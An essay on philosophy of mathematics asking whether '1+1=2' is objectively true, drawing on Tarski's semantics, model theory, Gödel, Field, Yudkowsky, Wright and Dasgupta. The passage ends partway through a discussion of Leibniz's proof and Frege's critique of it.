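# Is the Meaning of "1+1=2" Objective? Symbols, Interpretation and Mathematical Truth

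## Formal sentences, interpretations and truth

"1+1=2" is an equation of elementary arithmetic and a standard example of an objective truth, one that holds whatever anyone thinks about it. It is also a row of five marks, and nothing in their shape connects them with numbers. People could have chosen other shapes, and in other places and centuries they did. This raises the question of how a truth that seems independent of human choices can be expressed in symbols that depend entirely on them.

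Much of the puzzle goes away if we are careful about what the word "true" applies to, but the more interesting part remains. The tools we need come from mathematical logic, and largely from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski (1901–1983), who set out in the late 1920s to define truth with mathematical precision.

### Strings, sentences and propositions

A string is a sequence of marks, considered apart from any meaning. "1+1=2", "I+I=II" and "one and one make two" are three different strings, and someone who knew no arithmetic could copy them and tell them apart. Each string becomes an interpreted sentence, which is true or false, when we specify what its marks stand for. A proposition is what an interpreted sentence expresses. On their usual readings, all three sentences express the same proposition.

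Conversely, a single string can express different propositions, or none, depending on how it is interpreted, and this is the only sense in which the marks are arbitrary.

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, noted that people apply the word "true" to beliefs, sentences and propositions. He chose sentences, remarking that nobody seemed to have made the notion of a proposition quite clear. But an expression that is true in one language can be false or meaningless in another, so anyone who calls a sentence true has to have a language in mind. "'1+1=2' is true" is short for "'1+1=2' is true in the language of ordinary arithmetic".

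This kind of relativity is harmless. The German word "Gift" means poison, and it does not follow that the contents of a bottle are a matter of opinion. (Philosophers still disagree about what propositions are, so Tarski's caution was fair. The word remains handy for whatever the three notations have in common.)

### A language without meaning

We usually read ordinary notation with its meaning already in mind, so it is hard to consider the string of symbols separately. Logicians avoid this problem by building languages that start out with no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a formal language as a collection of strings over a fixed alphabet, with explicit rules that determine which strings belong.

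For arithmetic the alphabet can be very small. Zach (2025), in *Incompleteness and Computability*, a textbook on Gödel's theorems, uses one constant symbol, 0; a one-place function symbol for "successor", the operation that takes each natural number to the next; the two-place function symbols + and ×; and the relation symbol <. Equality, variables and the usual logical signs come on top. With S for successor, "1" is an abbreviation of S0 and "2" of SS0. Written out in full, the famous equation is

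S0 + S0 = SS0.

The grammar has rules for terms, which act as names, and rules for formulas. The symbol 0 and every variable are terms. Putting S before a term gives another term, as does putting + or × between two terms and enclosing the result in parentheses. Putting an equality sign between two terms gives a formula, and a formula with no free variables is a sentence.

Since 0 is a term, so is S0, and therefore so is SS0. Placing a plus sign between S0 and S0 gives another term, S0+S0, and joining that to SS0 with an equality sign gives S0+S0=SS0, the formal version of "1+1=2". It contains no variables, so it is a sentence. No sequence of these steps produces "0+=S". Checking all this requires no knowledge of numbers.

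Parentheses, which people omit when no confusion is likely, ensure that each formula can be constructed in exactly one way. Without them, "1+1×2" could be read as (1+1)×2, which is 4, or as 1+(1×2), which is 3. Logicians prove this uniqueness as a theorem because a definition of truth that follows a sentence's construction could otherwise assign two truth values to the same string.

One might object that people don't ordinarily write S0+S0=SS0, so facts about it are not facts about the everyday equation "1+1=2". On one of several views listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a formal language is a mathematical model of a natural one, much as a collection of point masses is a model of a system of bodies. It displays some features and simplifies the rest. The simplification seems mild for a sentence this short, though it is debatable whether "2" in everyday use abbreviates "the successor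 of the successor of zero".

### Interpretations and models

The sentence "He is killing all of them" is neither true nor false until we specify who "he" and "them" are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* specifies that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons in his loft. This added information is an interpretation of the sentence. An interpretation that makes the sentence true is called a model of the sentence.

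For a formal language, the required information is completely definite. An interpretation consists of a non-empty collection of things to talk about, called the domain, and an assignment of meanings to the symbols. It assigns an object in the domain to each constant symbol, an operation on the domain to each function symbol, and a relation on the domain to each relation symbol. Most logicians treat the equality sign differently, giving it the meaning "is the same thing as" in every interpretation.

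Logicians call the intended interpretation of arithmetic the standard model. Its domain is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The symbol 0 stands for the number zero, S for adding one, + for addition, × for multiplication and < for "is less than".

That description can seem to give no information, and Zach points to the reason. The textbook uses × for the multiplication symbol in the formal language and a raised dot for the operation on numbers. For addition, it follows the usual practice of using + for both, so the reader has to work out from context which is meant. The habit is convenient, and it probably encourages the feeling that "+" could not have stood for anything else.

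Mathematicians themselves rely on the plus sign having more than one meaning. A model of a theory is an interpretation in which all the theory's axioms are true, and one set of axioms can have many models. The axioms for abelian groups, a basic kind of algebraic structure, use the symbols +, − and 0, and the integers are one model of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* observes that the plus sign stands for different functions in different groups.

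### Tarski's definition of truth

Before defining truth, Tarski wanted a test that any definition would have to pass. The example in the 1944 paper is now famous: the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The arithmetical counterpart is:

"1+1=2" is true if, and only if, 1+1=2.

The quotation marks on the left of this equivalence form a name for a string, while on the right the string is used to talk about numbers, so the equivalence is not as empty as it looks. The difference is easier to see when the two sides use different notations. Someone could fail to know, for example, that "I+I=II" is true if, and only if, one and one make two. Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate for a language when it implies every equivalence of this form, one for each sentence of the language.

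A language has infinitely many sentences, so nobody can write down all the equivalences. Tarski's solution was to follow the grammar. Start with what the simplest expressions denote, then give a rule for each way of building something larger. In the modern version, for arithmetic, the rules begin like this:

- A constant symbol denotes the object that the interpretation pairs with it.
- A function symbol applied to some terms denotes the result of applying the corresponding operation to whatever those terms denote.
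- An equation is true exactly when the terms on its two sides denote the same thing.

Further rules cover "not", "and", "for all" and other logical expressions. The sentence "for all x, x+0=x" contains the part "x+0=x", which is neither true nor false, since x stands for nothing in particular. So Tarski first defined satisfaction, a relation between formulas and assignments of objects to variables. The number three, assigned to x, satisfies "x+0=x" if three plus zero is three. An assignment satisfies the whole sentence if "x+0=x" remains satisfied whatever number is assigned to x instead. A sentence with no free variables is true when every assignment satisfies it. Assignments make no difference to "1+1=2", which has no variables.

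All of these rules are in English, with some set theory, and not in the language of arithmetic. Tarski insisted on a second language to avoid the ancient paradox of the liar. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The test for truth gives the equivalence "L is true if, and only if, L is not true", which is a contradiction. Tarski traced the paradox to languages that contain names for their own sentences and a word "true" that applies to those sentences and satisfies every equivalence of this kind. Given the ordinary laws of logic, any such language is inconsistent.

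Tarski kept the logic but gave up applying a language's truth predicate to that language's own sentences. He defined truth for an object language in a separate metalanguage, which has to be richer in a precise sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) explains that the paradox does not return because the new predicate applies only to sentences of the object language, and none of those sentences contain it.

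The same problem arises in arithmetic, even though its sentences are about numbers, because logicians can use numbers as codes for sentences. No formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.

Anyone who applies Tarski's rules to "1+1=2" already understands another language well enough to talk about numbers in it, so nobody evaluates a sentence from outside all language.

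### Evaluating the equation

Here is the calculation for S0+S0=SS0 in the standard model.

1. "0" denotes the number zero.
2. "S0" denotes the successor of zero, which is one.
3. "S0+S0" denotes the result of adding one and one, which is two.
4. "SS0" denotes the successor of one, which is two.

Both sides denote the number two, so the equation is true in this interpretation. None of the four lines refers to the evaluator or the evaluator's opinions. If "+" were assigned a different operation, line 3 could give a different result, but that result would be about a different interpreted sentence.

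The calculation does not prove that one and one make two, because line 3 already uses that fact, stated in English. Anyone who doubted it would get stuck at that line. The rules link a string to a fact about numbers, but the fact has to be established separately.

"True in an interpretation" can also sound like a weaker thing than plain truth, as if logicians had discovered that arithmetic is only true for some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on model theory is blunt about this. "S is true in I" is a paraphrase of "S, when interpreted as in I, is true". Plain truth comes first, and the relative notion is a way of applying it to sentences whose symbols have no permanent meaning. (Tarski's 1933 definition dealt almost entirely with languages whose sentences already had their meanings. The version relative to an interpretation dates from a 1956 paper with Robert Vaught.)

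These rules capture only part of what people mean by "meaning". The sentence 0+SS0=SS0 gets the same final evaluation as the sentence for "1+1=2", with two on each side, yet most people would hesitate to call "zero and two make two" the same proposition as "one and one make two". An interpretation in the logician's sense still settles what the terms denote and which sentences are true, which is enough for asking about truth.

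### Truth and derivability

Another way to certify the equation is to derive it. A derivation is a finite series of steps from axioms and definitions to a sentence, in which each step follows a stated rule. The rules concern only the shapes of the strings of symbols, so a clerk or a computer can check a derivation without relying on what "+" stands for.

A very weak theory, such as Raphael Robinson's Q, is enough to prove sums. In Zach's presentation, Q has eight axioms covering successor, addition, multiplication and order. One can derive the correct sum of any two particular numbers from these axioms, and "1+1=2" is among the easiest cases.

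Derivability and truth are nonetheless different properties. Truth in the natural numbers concerns only one interpretation. In first-order logic, the standard system to which Q belongs, a sentence is derivable from some axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. So a derivation of "1+1=2" from Q shows that the sentence is true in all of Q's models, including any in which "+" stands for something unfamiliar.

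Some truths about the natural numbers cannot be derived in Q. One is the general law that x+y always equals y+x. Adding axioms for mathematical induction gives a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic, in which this law is derivable. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that continuing to add axioms in this way will still leave some truths underivable. In the general form that Zach gives, the theorem applies to any consistent theory in the language of arithmetic whose axioms a computer could recognise and which is strong enough to handle computable functions. In any such theory, there is a sentence such that neither it nor its negation is derivable. One of the two is true of the natural numbers, so some truth has no derivation in that theory.

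The summary of *Truth and Proof*, Tarski's popular 1969 article in *Scientific American*, describes results like Gödel's as the liar paradox turned into a constructive argument.

These points give no reason to doubt "1+1=2", which is both true in the standard model and derivable from modest axioms. But they do rule out simply equating the truth of an arithmetical sentence with its derivability from some chosen list of axioms.

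### What the definition leaves out

In the first line of the calculation, "0" denotes the number zero because the description of the standard model includes that pairing, and the same goes for "+" and addition. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argued that this leaves a serious gap. Tarski had explained the truth of whole sentences in terms of what their smallest parts denote, which Field thought was a major achievement, but had not explained what makes those parts denote anything.

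Tarski's account of denotation was a list. For German names of countries, a name denotes a thing if the name is "Frankreich" and the thing is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the thing is Germany, and so on. Field compared this with a nineteenth-century chemist who tries to define valence, the number that governs how an element combines with others, by listing potassium with +1, sulphur with −2 and so on through the elements. Every entry may be correct, but the list doesn't explain why an element has its valence. Scientists explained that later, when they found the structural features of atoms responsible for it. Field added that if such lists were enough, one could make witchcraft scientifically respectable by listing witches with their victims.

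Field thought that an explanation of why words mean what they do would have to mention speakers, because words get their meanings from how people speak and write. He saw some hope in the causal theories that Saul Kripke and others were then developing. On these theories, "Cicero" denotes Cicero partly because a chain of uses leads back to the man. It is not obvious how to extend them to "0" or "+", since numbers do not seem to cause anything.

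How much the complaint matters depends on what the definition is used for. Field granted that it is just what model theory needs, because model theorists ask which sentences are true if the symbols denote certain things. A stipulated list does no harm there. But the puzzle about "1+1=2" concerns marks that people actually use, and it is reasonable to want more than a list for those.

Three questions remain open. Who or what fixes the meaning of the symbols? Once that meaning is fixed, is the truth of the sentence also fixed for everyone? And if separate reasoners all arrive at "1+1=2", does their agreement show that the sentence is true, or only that they started from the same rules?

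## Objective meaning and universal meaning

When people call "1+1=2" objective, they may mean that anyone who saw the marks would read them the same way. Or they may mean that, once we have settled how to read the marks, the sentence's truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The two claims are easy to confuse, and most of the familiar "counterexamples" to 1+1=2 challenge only the first.

Universal semantics is the thesis that every possible interpreter would give a string the same meaning. Objective semantics is the thesis that, once we fix an interpretation, what a sentence says and whether it is true do not depend on who evaluates it.

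Let m(a, s) be the meaning that an interpreter a gives to a string s. According to universal semantics, m(a, s) = m(b, s) for all possible interpreters a and b. Let T(s, I) be the truth value of s under an interpretation I. According to objective semantics, this truth value depends only on s and I, so T needs no third argument for who is evaluating.

Suppose Ann reads "+" as addition and Bo reads it as "the larger of". They give "1+1=2" different meanings, which is enough to refute universal semantics. But each can work out that the sentence is true on Ann's reading and false on Bo's, since the larger of one and one is one. Neither calculation refers to Ann or Bo, so objective semantics can hold even if universal semantics is false.

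Conversely, "Asparagus is tasty" may mean the same thing to every English speaker, while its truth depends on whose taste is in question. In *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, Dasgupta (2025) describes John MacFarlane's theory that a single judgement of this kind can be true relative to one assessor and false relative to another.

Universal semantics also fails for real readers, not just the imaginary Bo. The NZ Herald covered a viral equation whose notation was deliberately ambiguous. In 8÷2(2+2), a well-known puzzle of this type, people who work strictly from left to right get 16, and people who treat 2(2+2) as a single unit get 1. When a friend asked the mathematician Amie Wilkinson which of two common procedures was correct, she texted back, "LOL. That's not math." With enough parentheses, the ambiguity disappears, and both (8÷2)×(2+2)=16 and 8÷(2×(2+2))=1 are true.

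### Where others draw the line

"Objective meaning" and "universal meaning" are not standard terms, but other people have drawn similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* separates semantic theories, which assign contents to the expressions of a language, from metasemantic theories, which state the facts that give expressions those contents. The American philosopher David Lewis similarly distinguished describing a possible language as an abstract system from describing the facts about people that make it the language they use. Facts about people help explain why "+" means addition, but once that meaning is fixed, they need not affect whether "1+1=2" is true.

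In an exchange on an internet forum, one participant maintained that truth always depends on context. The examples included "red", which varies with the lighting and the monitor, and the rule that 3 September follows 2 September, which failed in Britain in 1752, when the calendar skipped to the 14th. Another replied that context changes what such sentences mean, and that once the meaning is definite, the truth value no longer varies. They were unsure, though, how precise anyone could make this distinction.

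That doubt is reasonable. Dasgupta points out that the truth of any judgement depends partly on its content, so if the content depends on the judgement's role in a thinker's mental life, its truth depends on the thinker to that extent. Dasgupta thinks this alone shouldn't count as subjectivity, but finds it hard to say exactly how it differs from a case like "the salt is to the right of the pepper", which is true from one side of the table and false from the other. We could say that this sentence has one meaning and a truth value that varies with the viewer, or that each viewer means something different by it. For "1+1=2" the choice hardly matters, because the evaluator's position affects neither its meaning nor its truth value.

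The thesis of objective semantics is that ordinary arithmetical sentences leave nothing for an evaluator to fill in. One might also object that this is trivial, because an interpretation, in the logician's sense, already assigns a definite object to "2" and a definite operation to "+". But some expressions have no definite reference until we know whose words they are. If "2" meant "my favourite number", we couldn't use Tarski's rules to determine whether "1+1=2" is true until we knew whose favourite it was.

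### Sorting the counterexamples

Most alleged counterexamples give the symbols something other than their ordinary meanings. The string then says something else, or nothing.

| Reading | What "1+1=2" says | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | One and one make two | True |
| Base two | Nothing, because "2" is not a digit | None |
| Arithmetic modulo 2 | Odd plus odd is even | True |
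| "+" as "the larger of" | The larger of one and one is two | False |
| "+" as joining strings | "1" followed by "1" is "2" | False |

In base two, the sum is 1+1=10. The numeral "10" stands for one two plus zero ones, so the equation expresses the same proposition as "1+1=2" in another notation. 2+3=11 is correct in base four, where "11" stands for four plus one.

Arithmetic modulo 2 keeps only the remainder when a number is divided by 2. It has two elements, 0 for the even numbers and 1 for the odd ones, and counting on from 1 leads back to 0. Both "1+1=2" and "1+1=0" are true here, because "2", the successor of 1, is another name for 0. So "1+1=0" does not refute "1+1=2", though people sometimes offer it as a refutation of ordinary arithmetic. Taking remainders preserves sums, so every true equation between sums of natural numbers stays true, while some false ones, such as "1+1=0", become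 true.

Reading "+" as "the larger of" makes "1+1=2" express a falsehood. Mathematicians use this reading in tropical algebra, where the larger (or, in some versions, the smaller) of two numbers replaces their sum. Using "+" to join strings of text is even more common. In the programming language Python, 1+1 gives 2, while "1"+"1" gives "11", because the quotation marks turn the numerals into text.

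None of these readings affects the proposition that one and one make two. The explanation of the base-two case relies on it, since "10" would not be the right answer otherwise.

The case of water and alcohol is different, because the symbols "1", "+" and "2" keep their ordinary meanings. When a litre of water is mixed with a litre of pure alcohol, the mixture takes up a few per cent less than two litres, because the two kinds of molecule fit together more tightly. This refutes an extra assumption about liquids, that the volume of a mixture is the sum of the volumes that went into it. (The masses do add up.) Mixing liquids is a physical process, whereas addition is an operation on numbers. We also need addition to describe the result, since we get the two litres we compare the mixture with by adding one and one.

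It may seem suspicious that we never blame the arithmetic. *Reflections on Wittgenstein on the Normativity of Arithmetic* (Wright, 2025) describes Ludwig Wittgenstein's explanation, which is that mathematics is essentially regulative and mathematicians do not uncover truths. On such a view, "1+1=2" is a rule for describing what happens, and we say the mixture has lost volume because we hold the sum fixed. A platonist, who thinks that arithmetic describes abstract objects, would say that we hold the sum fixed because it is true. Both can agree that the experiment is no evidence against the sum.

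### What is up to us

These examples depend on people being free to use marks as they please. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disputing Definitions*, two characters argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound, and one insists that people may define a word however they like, as long as they use it consistently. That seems right, but choosing a definition settles very little. If "sound" means vibrations in the air, whether the tree made a sound still depends on whether the air vibrated.

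The same goes for numerals. Compare two claims:

- If people had used "2" as a name for three, the string "1+1=2" would have expressed a falsehood.
- If people had used "2" as a name for three, one and one would not have made two.

The claim about the string is correct but trivial, because any sentence could have meant something else. The claim about one and one is strong and seems wrong, because using "2" differently would have changed which proposition the string expresses, but not whether the proposition it actually expresses is true.

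The trivial claim doesn't establish the strong one. We decide what "+" means, and whether the string "1+1=2" is true depends on what "+" means, so we decide whether the string is true. It doesn't follow that we decide whether the proposition is true, much as choosing which question to ask doesn't amount to choosing the answer. Conventionalists, who think that our rules for using symbols make mathematics true, need a further argument to show that we decide this too.

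### Yudkowsky's neutrinos

Yudkowsky's *Math is Subjunctively Objective* (2008) is a dialogue with a sceptic who holds that 2+3=5 exists only in the imagination. The sceptic grants that two sheep and three sheep are five sheep, and that a calculator displays 5, but sees no need for any further fact. The sceptic argues that people believe 2+3=5 because they picture two dots and three dots and arrive at five, which is an event in the brain.

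Yudkowsky's narrator answers with a thought experiment in which a burst of neutrinos hits the narrator's neurons and causes them to come up with six dots. The narrator would then say "2+3=6", but 2+3 would still be 5, just as tampering with a calculator doesn't change arithmetic. So "2+3" can't just mean "the number my brain comes up with".

The sceptic can reasonably reply that we judge that 2+3 would still be 5 with our present, undamaged brains, which apply their usual calculation to the imagined scenario and get the usual result. Someone with a damaged brain would insist just as firmly that 2+3=6 whatever anyone thinks.

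The narrator accepts all of this, but denies that explaining the belief discredits it. A calculator could compute the answer to "What is 2+3?" or to "What do I output when someone enters 2+3?" Any output would correctly answer the second question, so a calculator designed to answer it would be useless. Brains, too, can work on questions that aren't about brains. A brain that is working properly provides evidence about the sum, just as a neutral psychiatrist's report is evidence about a defendant, even if the psychiatrist would have written a different report had the defence paid for one.

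A quantity is "subjunctively objective" if it would stay the same even if people thought differently about it. Most things are like this, including gravity, which would still hold us down if we changed our minds about it. Whether it is all right to kiss someone is an exception, because it depends on whether that person wants to be kissed.

One commenter on the essay noticed a weakness in this test of objectivity. Someone might hold a political opinion so firmly that they cannot imagine any circumstances in which it would be false, and this could simply show a lack of imagination. Likewise, a person who thinks tastiness is a property of asparagus itself will judge that asparagus would still be tasty even if everyone hated it. Passing the test shows how a person uses a concept, but the person could be wrong about whether anything in the world matches it. Yudkowsky concludes only that something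 may seem independent of thought because it is independent.

The essay argues that sheep, rocks, calculators and brains must have something in common because they all agree and successfully predict one another. When the sceptic asks where this something is, the narrator replies, "Damned if I know." But not everything agrees, as water and alcohol show. Another commenter rightly notes that applying sums to rocks requires the additional claim that combining rocks follows the rules of addition, and that this claim rests on ample empirical evidence.

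In *[SEQ RERUN] Math is Subjunctively Objective*, a 2012 discussion of the essay, a commenter proposed defining "three" as the set of all three-membered sets of actual objects, and "two" and "five" in the same way. "2+3=5" would then mean that the union of any set in two with any set in three is in five. As stated, this is false, because the sets can overlap. If two sheep are by the gate, three are lame, and both of the sheep by the gate are lame, the union has three members. The definition works only for sets that don't overlap, and whether they overlap is a question about the sheep. So the agreement among flocks and rock piles mainly supports the claim that addition fits them, and less clearly supports a further fact about numbers.

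In another forum discussion, one participant denied that such facts are special. The participant suggested that saying 2+2=4 in every universe is like saying that 1.f3, a pawn move that exposes the king, is a poor chess opening in every universe. In this view, both claims are true only if we stipulate some axioms, and the axioms are meaningful because of facts about our universe.

Somebody replied with a clearer example. In chess, two cooperating players can reach checkmate from the starting position in two moves each. Beings without chess would not understand this sentence, but we could replace the word "chess" with the complete rules. The sentence would then mean that a game with those rules can end in that way, which is as true for them as for us. They may have less use for it, but that doesn't make it false or meaningless. There are infinitely many sums of enormous numbers that nobody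 will ever need, and it would be strange to call those false or meaningless. The first participant conceded the point.

Like "1+1=2", the chess sentence is objective even though it isn't universal. But people invented chess, so anyone who hoped that arithmetic was objective in a stronger sense will still want to know what that sense could be.

### Senses of "objective"

The website Meaningness, which is about meaning in the sense of significance and purpose, argues that the slogan "no objective meaning" is appealing because people shift between different senses of "objective". People can make the same mistake when they argue about arithmetic.

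In one demanding sense, something is objective only if it is mind-independent. Pantsar (2021), in *Objectivity in Mathematics, Without Mathematical Objects*, counts something as mind-independent if it does not depend on human conventions, practices, languages or thoughts. The string "1+1=2" clearly depends on human conventions. Whether the proposition it expresses is mind-independent depends on what numbers are, and platonists disagree about that with those who think people construct them. Many philosophers set aside questions about mathematical objects and ask only whether mathematical statements are objective. They call this "Kreisel's dictum", after the logician Georg Kreisel, but Pantsar notes that the review usually credited with it does not state it explicitly, and that it is unclear whether Kreisel ever did.

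Mind-independence is also too strict as a general definition of objectivity. If Ann has a headache, that is a fact about her mind, but nobody else's opinion can make it false.

Dasgupta draws a different contrast, in which a judgement is subjective if its truth depends on one's point of view and objective if it does not. The diners who disagree about the salt and the pepper differ only in where they are sitting, which is not a mental property, so subjectivity is not the same as dependence on minds. Whether a shape is square, however, does not depend on where one sits. "1+1=2" is similar, because working out what the two sides of the equation denote does not depend on the evaluator's position, tastes or culture.

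A point of view can also belong to a whole species, as it does if being red is a matter of looking red to typical humans. In the extreme case, which Dasgupta calls "Kantian", it would belong to every creature capable of having a view. Dasgupta doubts that there are uncontroversial examples, but the possibility makes it harder to show that arithmetic is objective. Suppose that nothing could be a thinker without counting as we do. Then no possible thinker would dissent from 1+1=2, but its truth might still reflect the point of view that all thinkers share.

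Others take objectivity to be agreement between subjects, and "1+1=2" gets about as much agreement as any sentence can. Molinini, in *The weak objectivity*, defends a relative of this idea, in which mathematical objectivity comes in degrees and grows out of cross-checking, both within mathematics and through its contact with the empirical sciences. An elementary sum presumably scores very high. But whole communities have agreed on falsehoods, so agreement is better as evidence of objectivity than as a definition of it. (How far actual minds agree about number, and whether ideal reasoners would have to, are separate questions.)

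There isn't much evidence on what mathematicians themselves think. Pantsar mentions a questionnaire in which 82.4% of "professional mathematicians" believed in the objectivity of mathematical knowledge. The questionnaire was open to anyone on the internet, so nobody knows whether the respondents were mathematicians. Their other answers also suggested that their views about knowledge were inconsistent.

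### Wright's tests

The British philosopher Crispin Wright wanted something more exact than these contrasts. His 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*, which he revisits in *Replies Part III* (Wright 2012), proposed four tests for whether a subject deserves a realist treatment. The tests apply to whole subjects, such as comedy, ethics or arithmetic. In Wright's view, we can call sentences "true" in all of them, but truth may amount to more in some than in others. Stewart Shapiro applied the tests to mathematics in 2007 and, as Pantsar reports, concluded that mathematical discourse is objective.

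One test is whether truth can outrun evidence. In a subject where it can't, the following holds for every statement P:

P if and only if it is possible to know that P.

If a joke is funny, presumably somebody could find that out, but some mathematical truths seem to be beyond anyone's ability to discover. Some well-defined problems look too complex for anyone to solve for large inputs, and some statements are too long for anyone to grasp. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that no single formal system proves all the truths of arithmetic. Pantsar cautions that the theorem doesn't show any particular truth to be unknowable, since a truth that one system leaves unproved may be provable in another.

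The test is of little use for "1+1=2" itself, which a child can check. Intuitionists deny that a mathematical statement could be true if no proof of it were possible, and they accept 1+1=2 like everyone else. Wright did not think realism requires evidence-transcendent truth in any case. Even where the best enquiry is bound to find the truth, a realist can hold that it responds to facts that were already there.

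That thought leads to a test named after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The arithmetical version is whether people who calculate carefully get two because one and one make two, or one and one make two because that is what those people get. Yudkowsky's narrator takes the realist side, holding that humans came to think 2+3=5 because 2+3 did equal 5. Most people would probably agree, but their agreement is hardly an argument, and a philosopher who thinks that our practice of calculating constitutes arithmetic will choose the other answer. Pantsar leaves out such tests, saying that they add nothing substantial to the next test.

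Wright calls it cognitive command. If two cameras produce conflicting pictures of the same scene, at least one of them has malfunctioned. So if people who disagree are both trying to represent how things are, at least one of them must have fallen short in some way, and we should be able to know this in advance, without investigating the particular dispute. By contrast, when one diner finds stewed tripe delicious and another finds it disgusting, there may be no mistake on either side. (Making sense of this is harder than it looks, because contradictory opinions can't both be true. Wright's solution is to weaken the logic, so that "not both" no longer implies that one opinion in particular is false.)

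A shortcoming can lie in a method itself, even when people apply it correctly. Wright imagines a tribe that predicts the weather by rolling dice. Two members may both roll correctly and still get conflicting forecasts.

Simple sums appear to pass the test for objectivity easily. Pantsar observes that if someone claims that 2+2=5, as a Dostoevsky character does, people would not normally treat this as a blameless disagreement. The answer is less obvious in more advanced mathematics. Mathematicians have disagreed about the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, and one could say that set theory with the axiom and set theory without it are two systems, neither more correct than the other.

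Still, 1+1=2 may pass this test too easily. If someone calmly and persistently denied it, and we could find no slip, we would probably conclude that they meant something else by "+" or "2". We would then treat the disagreement as a difference of interpretation, like Ann and Bo's. If we reclassify every persistent dissenter this way, no faultless disagreement can remain, whether or not there is an independent fact for people to get wrong. Reclassifying them may well be justified, but then passing the test depends largely on that justification.

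Wright had already raised a related problem about science in the 1992 book, and Shapiro later pressed it. Two scientists might start with different background theories, interpret their data accordingly and never converge, without either breaking a rule of good method. Cognitive command seems to fail here, but it would be rash to infer that physics doesn't describe anything. Wright replies that a realist can count the limits of the method as the shortcoming, but admits that this presupposes realism, so the test can't settle the debate over realism. 1+1=2 is very different from such cases, because it involves no theory-laden data to interpret.

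The remaining test is the width of a subject's cosmological role, meaning how far its facts help to explain things other than people's beliefs and attitudes about them. Arithmetic has a wider role than chess. A fact about chess endings explains little beyond what happens in chess games, while arithmetic is used in explanations throughout science and everyday life, such as why one passenger and another fill a two-seat bench. But Pantsar notes that scientific explanations might be able to do without mathematics. Perhaps the passengers and the seats are enough to explain why the bench is full, and the numbers are only a convenient way to describe them. Partly for this reason, Pantsar endorses Shapiro's result only as a finding about how mathematics appears.

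Wright also raises a problem for the whole project. When we judge that arithmetic has cognitive command, we want that judgment to be objective too. If cognitive command is the measure of objectivity, we have to ask whether our judgment has it, then whether our judgment about that judgment has it, and so on. Wright does not claim to have a solution. The tests still clarify what realists and their opponents disagree about, but they may never settle the disagreement.

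### Dasgupta on the right concepts

According to Dasgupta, a judgement whose truth is independent of us may still not be fully objective. In football, a striker is offside, roughly, if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a team-mate passes the ball. Whether she is offside depends only on where the players are. But people made up the rule, and in 1866 it referred to the third-last player. Only our taste in games makes today's concept the right one. Dasgupta calls the judgement "alethically objective", since its truth doesn't depend on us, and "conceptually subjective", since the suitability of its concepts does. "Electrons are negatively charged" would be objective in both respects, provided that being an electron and having a charge are categories that exist in the world independently of us.

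Dasgupta then asks what it would take for some concepts to be right independently of us. David Lewis and Ted Sider proposed that a few properties are "natural" and the rest are not. This isn't enough to make some concepts right, because we must add that it is right to think in terms of natural properties. Another community could sort gemstones by the philosopher Nelson Goodman's concept "grue", which applies to green things first observed before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. They could have counterparts of our words "natural" and "right", the first applying to grue and the second to the concepts they use. Our position and theirs would then be symmetrical. Only a further fact, that one set of concepts is really the right one, could break the symmetry. If we try to reduce this fact to something else, the other community can produce a counterpart of that too. Dasgupta concludes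 that the fact would have to be irreducibly normative, a basic fact about how one should think.

The conclusion affects alethic objectivity too. We need a boundary between thinker and world to say that a truth depends on the world and not on the thinker, and if we merely drew that boundary where it suited us, the contrast loses its significance. Dasgupta doesn't believe in irreducibly normative facts, and therefore gives up objectivity in this full sense. A weaker kind remains, in which a judgement reflects the world and not us, given the boundary we happen to draw. Dasgupta doesn't mind people calling this objectivity, as long as they agree that it has lost its metaphysical importance.

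The paper's examples are footballers, gemstones and electrons, but the idea extends easily to arithmetic. Addition and "the larger of" are two of infinitely many operations on the numbers, most of which nobody has named. Perhaps addition stands out only because creatures like us combine flocks and settle debts, in which case "1+1=2" is conceptually subjective, like the judgement about the striker. If addition stands out regardless of us, Dasgupta's argument implies that there is a basic fact about which operations one ought to think about.

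The thin kind of objectivity is enough for objective semantics, which does not involve any claim about which concepts are the right ones. People who had never thought of addition would have no sentence with the same meaning as "1+1=2". They would not be disagreeing about whether 1+1=2, because they could not ask the question.

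## How 1+1=2 follows from definitions

Most people know from counting that one and one make two. Philosophers and mathematicians have also tried to prove it using only definitions of the numbers and a few general laws. Tarski's rules link the string "1+1=2" to a fact about numbers, but they don't prove that fact.

### Leibniz's proof

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave a famous early proof of this kind in the *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, a reply to John Locke from the early 1700s. As Nutting explains in *Understanding Arithmetic through Definitions* (2013), the sum is 2+2=4 and the proof starts from three definitions:

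- 2 is 1 and 1.
- 3 is 2 and 1.
- 4 is 3 and 1.

Leibniz also assumes that an equation stays true when we replace something in it with its equal. The proof is then a single chain:

2 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

The definition of 2 turns the second "2" in "2+2" into "1+1", the definition of 3 turns "2+1" into "3", and the definition of 4 turns "3+1" into "4".

Under this method, 1+1=2 needs no proof, because "2 is 1 and 1" is already the definition of 2. Leibniz likewise wrote that "one and two is three" is only the definition of the term "three".

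The German logician Gottlob Frege found a gap in the proof in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). Leibniz left out the parentheses, and they matter here. Replacing the second "2" in 2+2 gives 2+(1+1), but to replace "2+1" with "3" we need (2+1)+1. None of the definitions permits this regrouping. Leibniz was silently using the associative law of addition:

(a + b) + c = a + (b + c)

The law may look too obvious to mention, but it fails for other operations. With subtraction, (5−2)−1 is 2 and 5−(2−1) is 4.

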